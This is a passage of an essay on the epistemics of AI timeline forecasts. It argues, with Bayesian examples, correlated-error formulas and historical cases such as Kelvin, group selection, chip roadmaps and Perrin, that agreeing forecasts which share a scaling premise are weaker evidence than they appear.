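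Schupbach would rather drop independence altogether. On his view, a further method adds support when it can separate the favoured explanation of the earlier results from a rival. Brown's minerals were valuable because they ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause of the motion. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that this account has limits when the agreeing results come from models. Schupbach's account still suggests a test for timelines. A rival explanation of several similar early dates is that all the forecasters projected compute too optimistically. A new method can test that explanation only if it would have given a different date if the projection were wrong.

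### A Bayesian example

The following example puts numbers on the loss. Its probabilities are invented, but readers can replace them with their own.

Suppose scaling continues with probability 0.7, and the milestone arrives by some date with probability 0.5 if scaling continues and 0.1 if it breaks. Before anyone consults a method, the probability of arrival by that date is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 38%.

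Each method then gives either an early or a late answer. If scaling continues, a method gives "early" with probability 0.8 when that is correct and 0.2 when it is wrong. If scaling breaks, it gives "early" with probability 0.8 whether or not that is correct, because the forecaster extended the trends before they broke. The methods' errors are otherwise independent.

| Future | Starting probability | One method gives "early" | Three methods all give "early" | Probability after three agree |
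|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling continues, milestone arrives | 35% | 80% | 51.2% | 53.4% |
| Scaling continues, milestone late | 35% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Scaling breaks, milestone arrives | 3% | 80% | 51.2% | 4.6% |
| Scaling breaks, milestone late | 27% | 80% | 51.2% | 41.2% |

Each figure in the last column is the starting probability multiplied by the chance of three early answers, then divided by the total of those products. The two futures in which the milestone arrives add up to 58%. The first early answer raises the probability that it arrives from 38% to 52%, the second to 57% and the third to 58%. However many methods agree, that probability never rises above 58.5%.

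When the methods agree, the future in which scaling continues but the milestone is late becomes very unlikely, because three methods that usually work would rarely all be wrong. Agreement can't make the futures in which scaling breaks any less likely relative to the one where everything goes as expected, because the methods give the same answers in all of them. The ceiling is reached when the second row falls to zero, which gives 38/65, or about 58%.

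If scaling continues, a method is four times as likely to give an early answer when that answer is right as when it is wrong. Treating the three methods as independent would therefore multiply the odds by 64 and give a probability of about 98%. That is too high because a method can fail if scaling breaks, and because the methods aren't independent. Allowing for the chance that scaling breaks, a single early answer multiplies the odds by only about 1.7, which lowers the probability to 76%. Accounting for the dependence between the methods as well lowers it to 58%.

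With the same numbers, the methods' answers are independent if the milestone arrives early but not if it is late. In futures where it is late, each method wrongly answers "early" 46% of the time, but this rises to 65% when another method has made the same mistake. All three are wrong in 23% of those futures, compared with 0.8% in Wimsatt's calculation.

One method of equal quality that worked whether or not scaling continued would help much more. An early answer from it alone would raise the probability from 38% to 71%, more than any number of methods that depend on scaling could. Added to the three that already agree, it would raise the probability from 58% to 85%.

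Here, three methods agreeing on an early answer lowers the probability that scaling continues from 70% to 54%. If scaling continued, the milestone would still be late half the time, and the methods would usually predict that. Unanimous early answers are therefore more common when a break in scaling has stopped the methods from working.

These results depend heavily on whether any of the forecasters would see, before the date arrived, that the shared assumption was wrong. If some of them would see a break in scaling coming, so that each method gives "early" only half the time in those futures, three agreeing methods raise the probability to 83%. If a break would instead mislead all the methods together, so that either all or none of them give "early", three agreeing methods give only 48%, which is less than one method gives by itself.

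### When the forecasts are dates

Real forecasts give dates and not just "early" or "late", and for these a standard formula from statistics is more convenient. Suppose n forecasts each have a typical error σ, and ρ is the correlation between any two of their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The variance of their average is

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With no correlation this becomes σ²/n, the familiar result that averaging more estimates reduces the error. Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the number of independent forecasts that would be equally accurate:

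n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.15 independent ones (3 / 2.6). If each is typically wrong by three years, averaging three independent forecasts would cut the typical error to 1.7 years, but averaging these three cuts it only to 2.8.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 3 forecasts | Worth of 33 forecasts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
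| 0 | 3 | 33 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

The limit in the last column is 1/ρ. The 33 superforecasters who dated the four-test AI system in 2022 would have been worth four or five independent opinions even if the correlation between their errors was only 0.2. Nobody has measured this correlation for AGI forecasts, because the errors won't be known until AGI arrives.

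The limit exists because each forecast's error has a shared part, such as a wrong projection of compute, and a part of its own, such as a bad guess about the skill level the milestone needs. The shared part has variance ρσ² and is the same in every forecast, so averaging does not reduce it. The separate parts have variance (1 − ρ)σ² and do average out. At a correlation of 0.8, the shared error is typically twice as large as each forecast's own.

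Forecasts with the same inputs could lie within months of one another and still all be several years off, because the distance between them depends only on the errors they don't share. In the example with three-year errors and a correlation of 0.8, the forecasts would typically lie about 1.3 years from their average, while that average would typically be wrong by 2.8 years. A reader who took the spread as a measure of uncertainty would underestimate the likely error by a factor of about two.

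### Three anchors in one model

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update is a real case for testing these ideas, because the project explains how it arrived at each date. It uses three groups of data, which it calls anchors, to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need.

The original anchor was METR's time horizon. A forecaster guesses how long a coding task an AI must be able to complete to count as an automated coder, then works out how much effective compute would produce that horizon. Both the guess and the shape of the trend are very uncertain. The authors prefer a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less effective compute than the last, because they expect AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), Kokotajlo reported that replacing this trend with an exponential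 one moved his date for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. The date moved back to 2030 if he also assumed that horizons doubled every four months.

The authors now give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, as an anchor. The model already calculates uplift from the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of capability. Fitting this calculation requires today's uplift, the distribution of difficulty across coding tasks, and the level of capability at which AI can do all the coding. In the other two versions, the horizon or revenue trend sets that level. In the uplift version, the forecaster enters how fast uplift is growing now, and the level follows from the fit. The median case implies that an automated coder would make engineers 32 times as fast.

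The data behind this anchor are weak. In surveys of Anthropic employees, reported uplift rose from 1.25x in September 2025 to 4x in April 2026, but the earlier figure is a median for 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. A METR study of developers found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, and METR thought this range was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo's own estimate of 2x lies between METR's range and the April survey figure.

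The remaining anchor is revenue. The authors fit a curve relating capability to the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. They then guess that company's revenue when an automated coder exists. They acknowledge that the curve omits two other influences on revenue, profit margins and the share of its compute a company uses to serve customers. Because they expect revenue growth to slow soon, they assume 5x to 7x a year for now, although Anthropic's revenue had grown 10x a year for several years.

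The model uses a single projection to turn each of the three requirements into a date, and a weighted mixture of the three gives the overall forecast. The AI Futures Project was surprised that the dates were similar and called this "a somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness, but stressed that it was still very uncertain.

Suppose, for illustration, that the anchors put an automated coder 25, 30 and 35 ECI points above today's best model. At 15 points a year, the three dates are 20, 24 and 28 months away. If growth slows immediately to 10 points a year, they are 30, 36 and 42 months away. The dates are still close together, but all three are 10 to 14 months later than first estimated.

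A change in the growth rate of effective compute is a bigger danger here than a wrong estimate of the current rate. The anchors are fitted to how quickly uplift, horizons and revenue are growing now. If the estimate of current growth in effective compute is too low, the estimate of how much an automated coder requires will also be too low, and the two errors largely cancel. A later slowdown in growth would not be offset in this way.

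### What the anchors share

The most obvious shared part is the projection of compute and research staff. Brendan Halstead, one of the three authors, called these projections "somewhat rough" and said the group had not updated them since December. He expected more spending on data centres than the group had projected, so this error might make the dates too late.

The anchors also all assume that a single quantity determines capability, which the project's members increasingly doubt. The same equations describe how much harder software improvements become to find, how much automated coding speeds up research, and how training data keep up. Eli Lifland, another author, suspects that the treatment of data makes the model's dates somewhat too early.

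The anchors also share judgements and data. The same people chose the parameters for all three. Kokotajlo arrived at his five-month doubling time partly by deferring to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and Lifland saw the results of the simplified uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters. The authors say they otherwise tried not to look at results while choosing, but may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Much of the evidence for both uplift and revenue also comes from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic were unusual, both anchors would be off in related ways.

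However, the anchors rely on measurements that can go wrong separately. METR's scores could overstate skill because its tasks are scored automatically, but that wouldn't affect Anthropic's sales. Engineers might exaggerate how much AI helps them, but that wouldn't change a test score. Sales could be a poor measure of coding ability if customers pay for AI mainly to do something else. Each threshold is also a separate guess about a different quantity. So the similar dates are evidence that the requirement is about right. The requirement was the weakest part of the forecast when it rested on time horizons alone.

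How much that is worth depends on whether the larger errors lie in the requirement or in the shared model. One revision gives a hint. Between the model that the project used for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025, and the model of December 2025, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, moved about five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the change into its causes:

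| What the authors changed | Delay | Would it move all three anchors today? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker effect of partial automation on research | about 2 years | yes |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | about 1 year | yes |
| Compute for experiments added as an input | about 1 year | yes |
| Other estimates, mostly about time horizons | about 1 year | mostly no |

About four of the five years came from parts that all three anchors now use. If errors in the current model had the same proportions, the shared error would be four times as large as each anchor's own. The anchors' errors would then have a correlation of about 0.94, and the three anchors would be worth 1.04 independent forecasts. One revision is too little evidence to establish those proportions, and the group has since fixed the mistakes it found. Still, comparing three anchors inside the old model would not have revealed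 most of the problem.

The three authors reacted to the agreement differently. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident than the model because the anchors gave similar results. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and, partly to allow for unknown problems, lowered its probability of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. Lifland moved his dates later for a similar reason. He had done the same with the old model, choosing 2030 for a superhuman coder when it gave him December 2028, and was glad he had when the new model gave an even later date. By the reasoning above, Halstead's and Lifland's adjustments are easier to defend, since agreement inside a model can't protect against a mistake in the model.

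Kokotajlo mentioned another result that agreed with the anchors. By August, events had followed *AI 2027* at roughly 70% to 90% of its pace. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This method compares events with a detailed earlier forecast, so it would show a slowdown that had already begun. But the same group wrote the scenario and graded it, and the calculation assumes that the recent pace will continue, so its dates would also be too early if a slowdown began next year.

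### When sharing costs little

Agreement between methods is still strong evidence about what will happen if scaling continues. In the Bayesian example, if we take continued scaling as given, the probability that the milestone arrives by the date starts at 50% and rises to 80% after one method gives an early date, 94% after two and 98.5% after three. Wimsatt's argument applies fully here because the methods' remaining errors are independent.

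The reply is weaker for readers who miss the condition or use the conditional answer as a plain forecast. The AI Futures Project states that its forecast assumes the fastest technically feasible development, a condition it adopted in August after finding that its authors had been inconsistent. This condition excludes deliberate slowdowns, but not every reason compute growth might falter, such as a shortage of power or chips. It is also unclear how the condition applies to a company that could technically expand but can't raise the money. Agreement among the anchors is therefore evidence for a forecast that assumes both the fastest feasible development and continued compute growth, though the project states only the first as a condition.

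Defenders can also say that different arguments always share some premises. Stegenga and Menon doubt that scientists ever have several kinds of evidence with entirely separate background theories. Two microscopes may both depend on wave optics, but this isn't a problem, because physicists have confirmed wave optics so thoroughly that we can treat its probability as one. A shared assumption makes agreement count for less only if the assumption is doubtful. Alexander relies on the same idea when he replies to Nostalgebraist that Moore's law is a background assumption, like the absence of a meteor strike.

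The example shows how well supported a premise has to be. The table changes only the probability that scaling continues.

| Probability that scaling continues | Before any method | After one early answer | After three | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 37% | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 38% | 52% | 58% | 58% |
| 90% | 46% | 69% | 83% | 84% |
| 99% | 50% | 79% | 97% | 98% |

If we are 99% confident that scaling will continue up to the date in question, three methods that share this premise are nearly as good as three independent ones. At 90%, their agreement is still very useful. At 70% or less, the methods after the first add only a few percentage points. So whether agreeing timelines count as strong evidence depends mostly on that confidence.

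That confidence should fall as the date gets further away. A footnote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. A simple formula consistent with this rule gives a trend that has lasted T years a probability of T / (T + t) of lasting t more. METR's time-horizon trend goes back about seven years, to 2019, so the formula gives it a 90% chance of lasting another nine months, 70% for three years and 50% for seven. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was 15 months away, which gives 85%, and Lifland's was more than three years away, which gives 67%. Agreement among methods is therefore worth more for Kokotajlo's date than for Lifland's.

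The formula ignores what we know about chips, money and electricity, so it is only a starting point. Someone with good evidence that enough data centres are already under construction could reasonably give a much higher probability for the next year or two. That confidence would come from evidence about compute, and a fourth method that extends the same trends would add nothing to it. In the example, establishing that scaling will continue would raise the probability from 58% to 98.5%, while another agreeing method would raise it by less than half a percentage point.

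## When have agreeing estimates shared a false premise?

No one will know how much error AI forecasts share until the milestones arrive or fail to arrive, but some older scientific disputes have been settled. In geology, evolutionary biology and the chip industry, specialists agreed for years on results that depended on false premises. In physics, a similar agreement about the number of molecules turned out to be right.

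### The age of the Earth

In the early 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated how long the Earth had been cooling. He assumed that it began as a uniformly hot molten ball, solidified, and then lost heat only by conduction through rigid rock. The cooled outer layer of such a body thickens with time, so the temperature near the surface rises more and more gently with depth. That gradient therefore gives the age:

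t = T² / (π · κ · G²)

Here T is the difference between the original temperature and the surface temperature, G is today's temperature gradient, and κ measures how readily heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took 3,900°C for T, 36°C per kilometre for G and about 37 square metres a year for κ, which gives about 100 million years. Allowing for measurement errors, he gave a range of 24 to 400 million years.

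Kelvin separately checked his estimate of the Earth's age against the age of the Sun. Gravity, which releases heat as matter falls together, was then the only plausible source of the Sun's energy, and on that basis the Sun could have shone at its present rate for no more than 100 million years. In *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007), the geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter say they think the agreement between the two results undoubtedly strengthened Kelvin's confidence. He later reduced his estimate for the Earth to about 20 million years.

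By 1900 other methods had given similar ages.

| Method | Estimate, in millions of years | Why it was far from 4,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling of the Earth (Kelvin) | 24 to 400, later about 20 | hot rock flows and carries heat upwards |
| Heat of the Sun (Kelvin) | at most 100 | nuclear fusion powers the Sun |
| Tidal friction (George Darwin, 1879) | at least 54 | it was only a minimum |
| Salt in the sea (John Joly, 1899) | 80 to 90 | salt also leaves the sea |
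| Thickness of sediment (several geologists) | mostly under 100 | rates vary, and much of the rock has gone |

Joly, an Irish geologist, divided the sodium in the oceans, about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tonnes, by the 1.6 × 10⁸ tonnes that rivers add each year. But sodium also returns to the land in salt beds and sea-floor rock, so his calculation gave roughly the average time sodium stays in the sea. Geologists who used sediment divided the total thickness of known layers by the rate at which layers form today. They had to assume a typical rate, and erosion had destroyed an unknown part of the record.

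George Darwin calculated how long tides would take to slow the Earth's rotation and push the Moon out to its present distance. He assumed the internal friction that would make this happen fastest, so his result of 54 million years was a lower limit. It is still correct, since the Moon is about 4.5 billion years old. Anyone who counted it as support for Kelvin was treating a minimum as an estimate. Readers of AI forecasts can make the same kind of mistake if they treat the Direct Approach's upper limit on the compute required as an estimate.

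So the methods had different false premises: a rigid interior, no unknown source of energy, and steady rates with nothing leaving the sea. But Kelvin's solar calculation, Joly's and the geologists' all divided a quantity by its current rate of change and left out a process that refilled or drained it. This shared reasoning doesn't explain why the answers were so close, since an unknown process could have made one method wrong by a factor of two and another by a factor of a thousand.

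Geologists' estimates of the Earth's age came to agree with Kelvin's partly because geologists adjusted to his figure. In 1859 Charles Darwin estimated that erosion took about 300 million years to carve one valley in southern England, but he dropped the figure from a later edition of *On the Origin of Species*. In 1867 the geologist Andrew Ramsay told Kelvin that he could suggest no limit to geological time, and that ten billion years was possible. By the end of the century most geologists accepted a finite age, and many accepted about 100 million years. Their method allowed a wide range of ages. In 1892 Archibald Geikie calculated that the sediments needed 73 to 680 million years to form, depending on the rate, and he thought 100 million would be enough. The historian Joe Burchfield argued in a 1975 book on the dispute that Kelvin's figure strongly influenced the geologists' own. Their results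 then appeared to confirm his.

When Kelvin and his allies pushed their estimate of the Earth's age down towards 20 million years, many geologists kept to 100 million. The dispute also helped geologists by making them treat the Earth's age as a quantity to estimate.

### John Perry's critique

John Perry, an engineer and former assistant to Kelvin, found the fault in the cooling calculation in 1894. He failed to persuade Kelvin privately and published his argument in *Nature* in 1895. He wrote that it was hopeless to expect an error in Kelvin's arithmetic and that critics should look at the assumptions.

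Perry asked what would happen if heat moved more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface. A hot, well-mixed interior would keep heating the underside of a thin solid lid, so the lid would stop thickening and the temperature gradient at the surface would stay steep. With a lid 50 kilometres thick and a fluid interior, the measured gradient fits any age up to two or three billion years. Changing this one premise raised Kelvin's limit at least fivefold without changing any of his measurements. England and his colleagues note that Kelvin's formula still gives only 24 to 96 million years with today's best values, so better data would not have exposed the error.

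Kelvin had evidence for a rigid Earth, since studies of tides in the solid Earth showed that at least the outer 1,500 kilometres are as stiff as steel. Perry replied that rock could be rigid over hours and still flow over millions of years, as shoemaker's wax does over months. Kelvin had used wax himself to demonstrate this behaviour for a theory about light, but he did not see that it could apply to the Earth. His premise held over the short timescales physicists had tested, but not over the millions of years his estimate covered.

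According to American Scientist, adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's calculation hardly changes the answer, although many geologists came to believe that his mistake was not knowing about radioactivity. Radioactive decay supplies about half of the heat now leaving the planet, but it takes place throughout a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick. In Kelvin's rigid Earth, only heat from the outer 100 kilometres, about 5% of the mantle's volume, could have reached the surface in 100 million years.

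Radioactivity mattered because it could be used to date minerals. Uranium decays into lead at a fixed rate, so the proportion of the two in a mineral shows its age. In 1907 the American chemist Bertram Boltwood published mineral ages between about 400 million and 2.2 billion years. His method did not depend on heat flow, rivers or sediment, so an error in the older calculations could not affect it. Joly defended the older estimates by suggesting that uranium might have decayed faster in the past, and geologists took about two more decades to accept the longer ages.

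AI timelines are easier to check than estimates of the Earth's age were, because anyone can compare this year's compute growth with last year's, whereas Kelvin's critics had to wait for new physics. A corrected compute projection would also change every compute-based AI forecast at once, while no single correction would have fixed all five estimates of the Earth's age. The geologists' deference to Kelvin is the closer parallel, since one XPT team likewise argued for deferring to Cotra and others. Unlike the Earth's age, the date of an AI milestone depends partly on what people do after reading the forecasts.

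### Models of group selection

The group-selection case is closer to Levins's subject than Kelvin's measurements are, because it involves mathematical models. Group selection is natural selection between groups. Some groups die out while others grow and found new ones, which could spread traits that help a group but put the individuals that carry them at a disadvantage. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own breeding to protect a shared food supply, and that group selection explains this restraint. Critics pointed out that an animal that bred without restraint would leave more offspring, so restraint should disappear within each group.

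In the 1960s and 1970s, theorists built many models of the conflict between group and individual selection. Levins himself published one in 1970. The models used different mathematics, but in most of them group selection could prevail only under narrow conditions. Biologists took the agreement as good evidence that group selection is weak.

In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade compared the assumptions, rather than the results, of about a dozen models of group selection. Several assumptions recurred, and each made group selection weaker. The most important concerned how new groups form. Many models sent migrants from all groups into one common pool, which Wade called the migrant pool, and drew the founders of each new group from it at random.

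A small example shows the effect. Selection between groups needs the groups to differ. Let V be how much the frequency of a gene varies from group to group, measured as a variance, and suppose that the gene's average frequency is p and each new group has N founders. The variance among the new groups is

migrant pool: p(1 − p) / 2N

single parent group: V · (1 − 1/2N) + p(1 − p) / 2N

With p at 0.5, ten founders and a starting variance of 0.05, the migrant pool gives a variance of 0.0125. If all the founders of each new group come from one parent group, the variance is 0.06, almost five times as large. The migrant-pool formula does not include the starting variance, V, so any differences that selection built up between groups disappear each time new groups form, leaving only differences due to random sampling for the next round.

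Other shared assumptions worked in the same direction. Some models assumed that every group contributed the same number of migrants, so a thriving group gained nothing from its size. Most attributed differences between groups to chance changes in how common a single gene was. Wade had already bred flour beetles in the laboratory, founding new populations from only the most productive or only the least productive existing ones. Productivity changed strongly within a few generations, which the models gave no reason to expect. These results helped him see which assumptions to doubt.

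Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, used Wade's review as his example of pseudo-robustness, agreement that only looks robust. The models varied in ways that made them seem independent, but their result came from a part that hardly varied. Wimsatt compared the migrant pool to blending inheritance, the old idea that offspring are an average of their parents. Biologists had long known that blending would destroy the variation that selection needs, but theorists who focused on genes and individuals did not notice that they had assumed something similar about groups.

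Wade's review showed that the number of agreeing models was almost no evidence about the question they were supposed to answer. It didn't show that group selection is strong in nature. The models' conclusion might still be right for other reasons, and many biologists think it is. Wilson and Wilson argue the opposite in *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, describing the study of social behaviour as in "theoretical disarray", partly because researchers are reluctant to revisit the rejection of group selection in the 1960s.

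The AI Futures Project's three anchors resemble these group selection models, but the project publishes the compute projection they share, and its members call it rough. The migrant pool was a convenient simplification that few people thought of as a claim about nature. It was also unrealistic from the start, whereas compute has grown fast for years and the doubt is about how long that will last. An AI forecaster is therefore less likely to overlook the shared assumption, but can't refute it in advance with a laboratory experiment as Wade could.

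### Processor clock speeds

The chip industry's case is the most similar to AI forecasting because experts projected an exponential trend in computing many years ahead. A processor's clock sets how many steps it takes each second, and for decades faster clocks sped up existing programs without any change to the software.

Chip makers and their suppliers planned together through the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The foreword to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) describes the roadmap as the result of a worldwide consensus process that "predicts the main trends" for the next 15 years. More than 800 people contributed to that edition. The table compares its projections with those in the ITRS *Executive Summary* (2005) and *Executive Summary* (2007). The last row gives approximate speeds of fast desktop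 processors on sale.

| Clock speed, in GHz | 2010 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 edition | 11.5 | 28.8 | not given |
| 2005 edition | 15.1 | 39.7 | 73.1 |
| 2007 edition | 5.9 | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| Actual | under 4 | about 4 | about 5 |

The roadmap committee's 2005 projection of clock speeds for 2016 was ten times too high. Clock speeds had almost stopped rising by the time the committee published it, yet the projection was higher than the one from 2001. In July 2005 Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, a committee member, described the new targets as "significantly more aggressive than previous versions" on several measures, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005).

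The limit was heat. The power that a transistor uses is proportional to C · V² · f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock speed. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed in 1974 that if engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its size, C and V also fall to 0.7, while f can rise by 43%. Power per transistor then falls by half, and so does its area, so each square millimetre of the chip gives off the same heat as before. If the voltage can't fall, power per transistor stays the same and the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation of chips. The voltage could not keep falling, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off.

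Designers had also raised clock speeds faster than this theory predicted. Borkar, an engineer at Intel, found that processor speeds had doubled with each generation, well above the predicted 43%. Andrew Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's chip design group, explained in *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002) that the extra gain came from doing less work in each clock cycle, and that designers were close to the practical minimum. His slides carried the headings "Speed knob running out" and "Power knob running out", and he compared the roadmap to a car whose drivers looked mostly in the rear-view mirror. Yet the same slides projected a clock speed of 28.8 GHz for 2016.

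The 2005 figures were also hard to reconcile with one another. The 2001 roadmap had assumed that processors would run at 0.4 volts by 2016. In 2005 the committee raised that to 0.8 volts, which quadruples the energy of each switch for the same capacitance. Yet it also raised the projected clock speed and held maximum power at 198 watts. In 2007 the committee finally cut its forecast for growth in clock speed from 17% a year to 8%, citing a limit of about 200 watts per chip, but it still expected transistors to get 17% faster each year. The assumption that faster transistors would lead to faster clocks had failed, and it is the same kind of claim as the conversion assumption in AI forecasting.

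One reason so many experts kept projecting faster clocks is that some of their agreement came from a single source. According to a later paper by Kahng, the design group set the roadmap's figures for density, clock speed and total power, so their appearance in one document was no evidence that separate teams had checked them. Another reason is that earlier warnings had been wrong. According to a forum review of the roadmaps, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, the 1999 edition warned that a "Red Brick Wall", a set of requirements with no known solution, might stop progress by 2005. Chip makers found new materials and kept going. When the reviewer asked Dennard whether the projections had been wishful thinking, he replied, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

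The reviewer also notes that the committee presented its numbers as targets, some without a known solution. Targets can be useful even if nobody reaches them, since suppliers need to know what to aim for. This makes the roadmap a weaker example of failed forecasting. But anyone outside the industry who used it to plan for 15 GHz processors in 2010 was still wrong, and readers had been promised predictions in the foreword.

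The number of transistors on a chip kept rising, but clock speed did not. Intel's main desktop processor of 2004 had 125 million transistors and ran at up to 3.8 GHz. Apple's M1 laptop chip of 2020, which is about the same size, has 16 billion and runs at 3.2 GHz. The transistor count doubled seven times in 16 years. Growth was somewhat slower than planned, since *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* reports that from 2008 density no longer doubled with each generation. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) has a chapter called "Power Is Now Limiting Growth in Computing Performance".

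Chip makers used the additional transistors to put several processors on one chip. This sped up a program only if programmers could divide its work among the processors, and often they could not. The work of training a neural network divides very well, so the compute available for AI kept growing fast after the clock-speed trend ended. A forecaster who extended the earlier trends would therefore have been wrong by a factor of ten about clock speeds and nearly right about transistor counts, while the accuracy of a forecast of program speed would have depended on the program. Someone who said in 2004 that "Moore's law will continue" could have meant any of the three.

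AI forecasters are in a weaker position than the roadmap committee to predict where their trend will break. The committee could calculate this from an equation that connected voltage, speed and heat, but AI researchers have no equally firm law for how much capability the next tenfold increase in effective compute will produce. However, chip designers were tied to clock speed, while AI developers can switch methods and keep capability rising, as they did with reasoning models. A stalled input is therefore weaker evidence against an AI forecast than stalled clock speed was against the roadmap.

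### Perrin and the number of molecules

Around 1900, some leading scientists still doubted that atoms exist. If atoms do exist, a standard amount of any substance, such as 2 grams of hydrogen or 32 grams of oxygen, contains the same number of molecules. This is Avogadro's number, N, and its modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. The French physicist Jean Perrin set out to measure it in as many ways as he could.

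In his best-known experiment he suspended tiny, equal-sized grains of resin in water. The grains settle under gravity while collisions with water molecules keep knocking them back up, so they thin out with height as the atmosphere does:

n(h) = n(0) · exp(−N · w · h / RT)

n(h) is the number of grains at height h, w is a grain's weight in water, T is the absolute temperature and R is a constant that chemists already knew from gases. Perrin counted grains through a microscope and found that for every 100 at the lowest level, there were 47 at 30 micrometres above it, 22.6 at 60 and 12 at 90. Each grain weighed about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons in water, so the counts gave an N of about 7 × 10²³.

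Other methods used different phenomena. One used Einstein's 1905 formula for how far a single grain wanders in a given time. Another used the brightness of the sky, because the amount of sunlight that air scatters depends on how many molecules it contains. Another used radioactivity. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger had counted the alpha particles that radium gives off, each of which becomes a helium atom. Measuring the volume of helium that a known amount of radium produces then gives the number of atoms in that volume almost by direct counting. In his 1913 book *Les Atomes*, Perrin listed 13 determinations of Avogadro's number, from 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³.

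The theory of molecular collisions explains the behaviour of resin grains but has nothing to do with counting alpha particles, so an error in it would have affected the grain experiments but not the helium result. The methods did share the premise that matter consists of atoms, but that was the claim under test. If it had been false, there would have been no reason for estimates based on the blue of the sky and the decay of radium to agree. Kelvin's shared premises were different because they could have been false whether the Earth was old or young.

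Each method also had its own checks. For the methods to hold, the grain counts had to fall by the same proportion at each step, and the distance a grain wandered had to grow with the square root of time. Perrin's laboratory confirmed both patterns. By 1909 Wilhelm Ostwald, the most prominent chemist among the doubters, had accepted atoms.

The wider set of methods established that N exists and is about 6 or 7 × 10²³, but agreement within one family of methods was a less reliable guide to accuracy. Perrin's four results from grains in water ranged only from 6.5 to 6.9 × 10²³, yet all were 8% to 15% too high. The same laboratory had obtained them with similar grains, so an error in measuring the grains may have affected them all.

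AI timelines have no real equivalent to Perrin's measurements. His methods measured one number that already existed, and other laboratories could repeat them. A date for AGI can't be measured, and every forecast depends on the future resembling some part of the past.

### Telling good agreement from bad

These cases suggest several questions to ask about a set of similar dates, none of them about how close the dates are. Kelvin's figures for the Earth and the Sun were close, and the group-selection models also reached similar conclusions.

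Changing a shared premise and recalculating can show how much the estimates depend on it. Perry did this with the assumption of a rigid interior and Wade with the common assumptions about groups, and in both cases the result changed much more than it had when others varied the details. The equivalent for AI forecasts is to halve the growth of compute in every method and see how far each date moves.

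The timescale of the supporting evidence also matters. Kelvin knew that rock is rigid over hours, but he applied this to millions of years. Chip makers knew that clock speeds had risen for decades while voltages fell, but they applied this to a period when voltages had nearly stopped falling. Similarly, the growth of compute since 2020 supports a forecast of 2028 better than one of 2040.

It also matters how much freedom each estimator had and whether they knew the expected answer. The geologists knew what Kelvin had said and could choose a rate of sediment formation anywhere within a factor of nine. Perrin also knew roughly what to expect, from earlier work on gases, but he had little left to choose once he had weighed and counted his grains. In AI forecasting, the threshold for a milestone is often the least constrained choice. Kokotajlo's simple method needs a guess at the speed-up that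 corresponds to an automated coder, and choosing 40 times instead of 20 adds about five months. This is less freedom than the geologists had, so it can explain why estimates agree to within a few months, but not why they agree to within a decade.

It also matters whether any method could have contradicted the others if their premise were false. Measurements of lead in uranium minerals could contradict Kelvin's estimate, and counts of alpha particles could have contradicted Perrin's. The roadmap committee could have checked its forecast against its own tables, where the voltage and power figures implied that the clock speeds were out of reach. A calculation combining the three figures would have shown the conflict without another forecast. AI forecasters can similarly check whether the compute a date requires is consistent with separate estimates of the money, chips and electricity available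 by then.

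## What do forecasts say if scaling is left out?

If compute models, benchmark trends and expert panels give similar dates because they share an assumption about compute growth, methods that leave compute out should give different dates. Several forecasters have built such methods by counting years of failed research, estimating how many insights AI still needs, extrapolating world economic growth, or inferring investors' expectations from bond prices.

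### Epoch AI's comparison

A 2023 literature review by Epoch AI compared five models. Its figures are now out of date because they come from Cotra's original inputs and from other models of the same period or earlier.

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight | Uses compute growth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 | yes |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 | in part |
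| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 | no |
| Insights-based model | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 | no |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 | in part |

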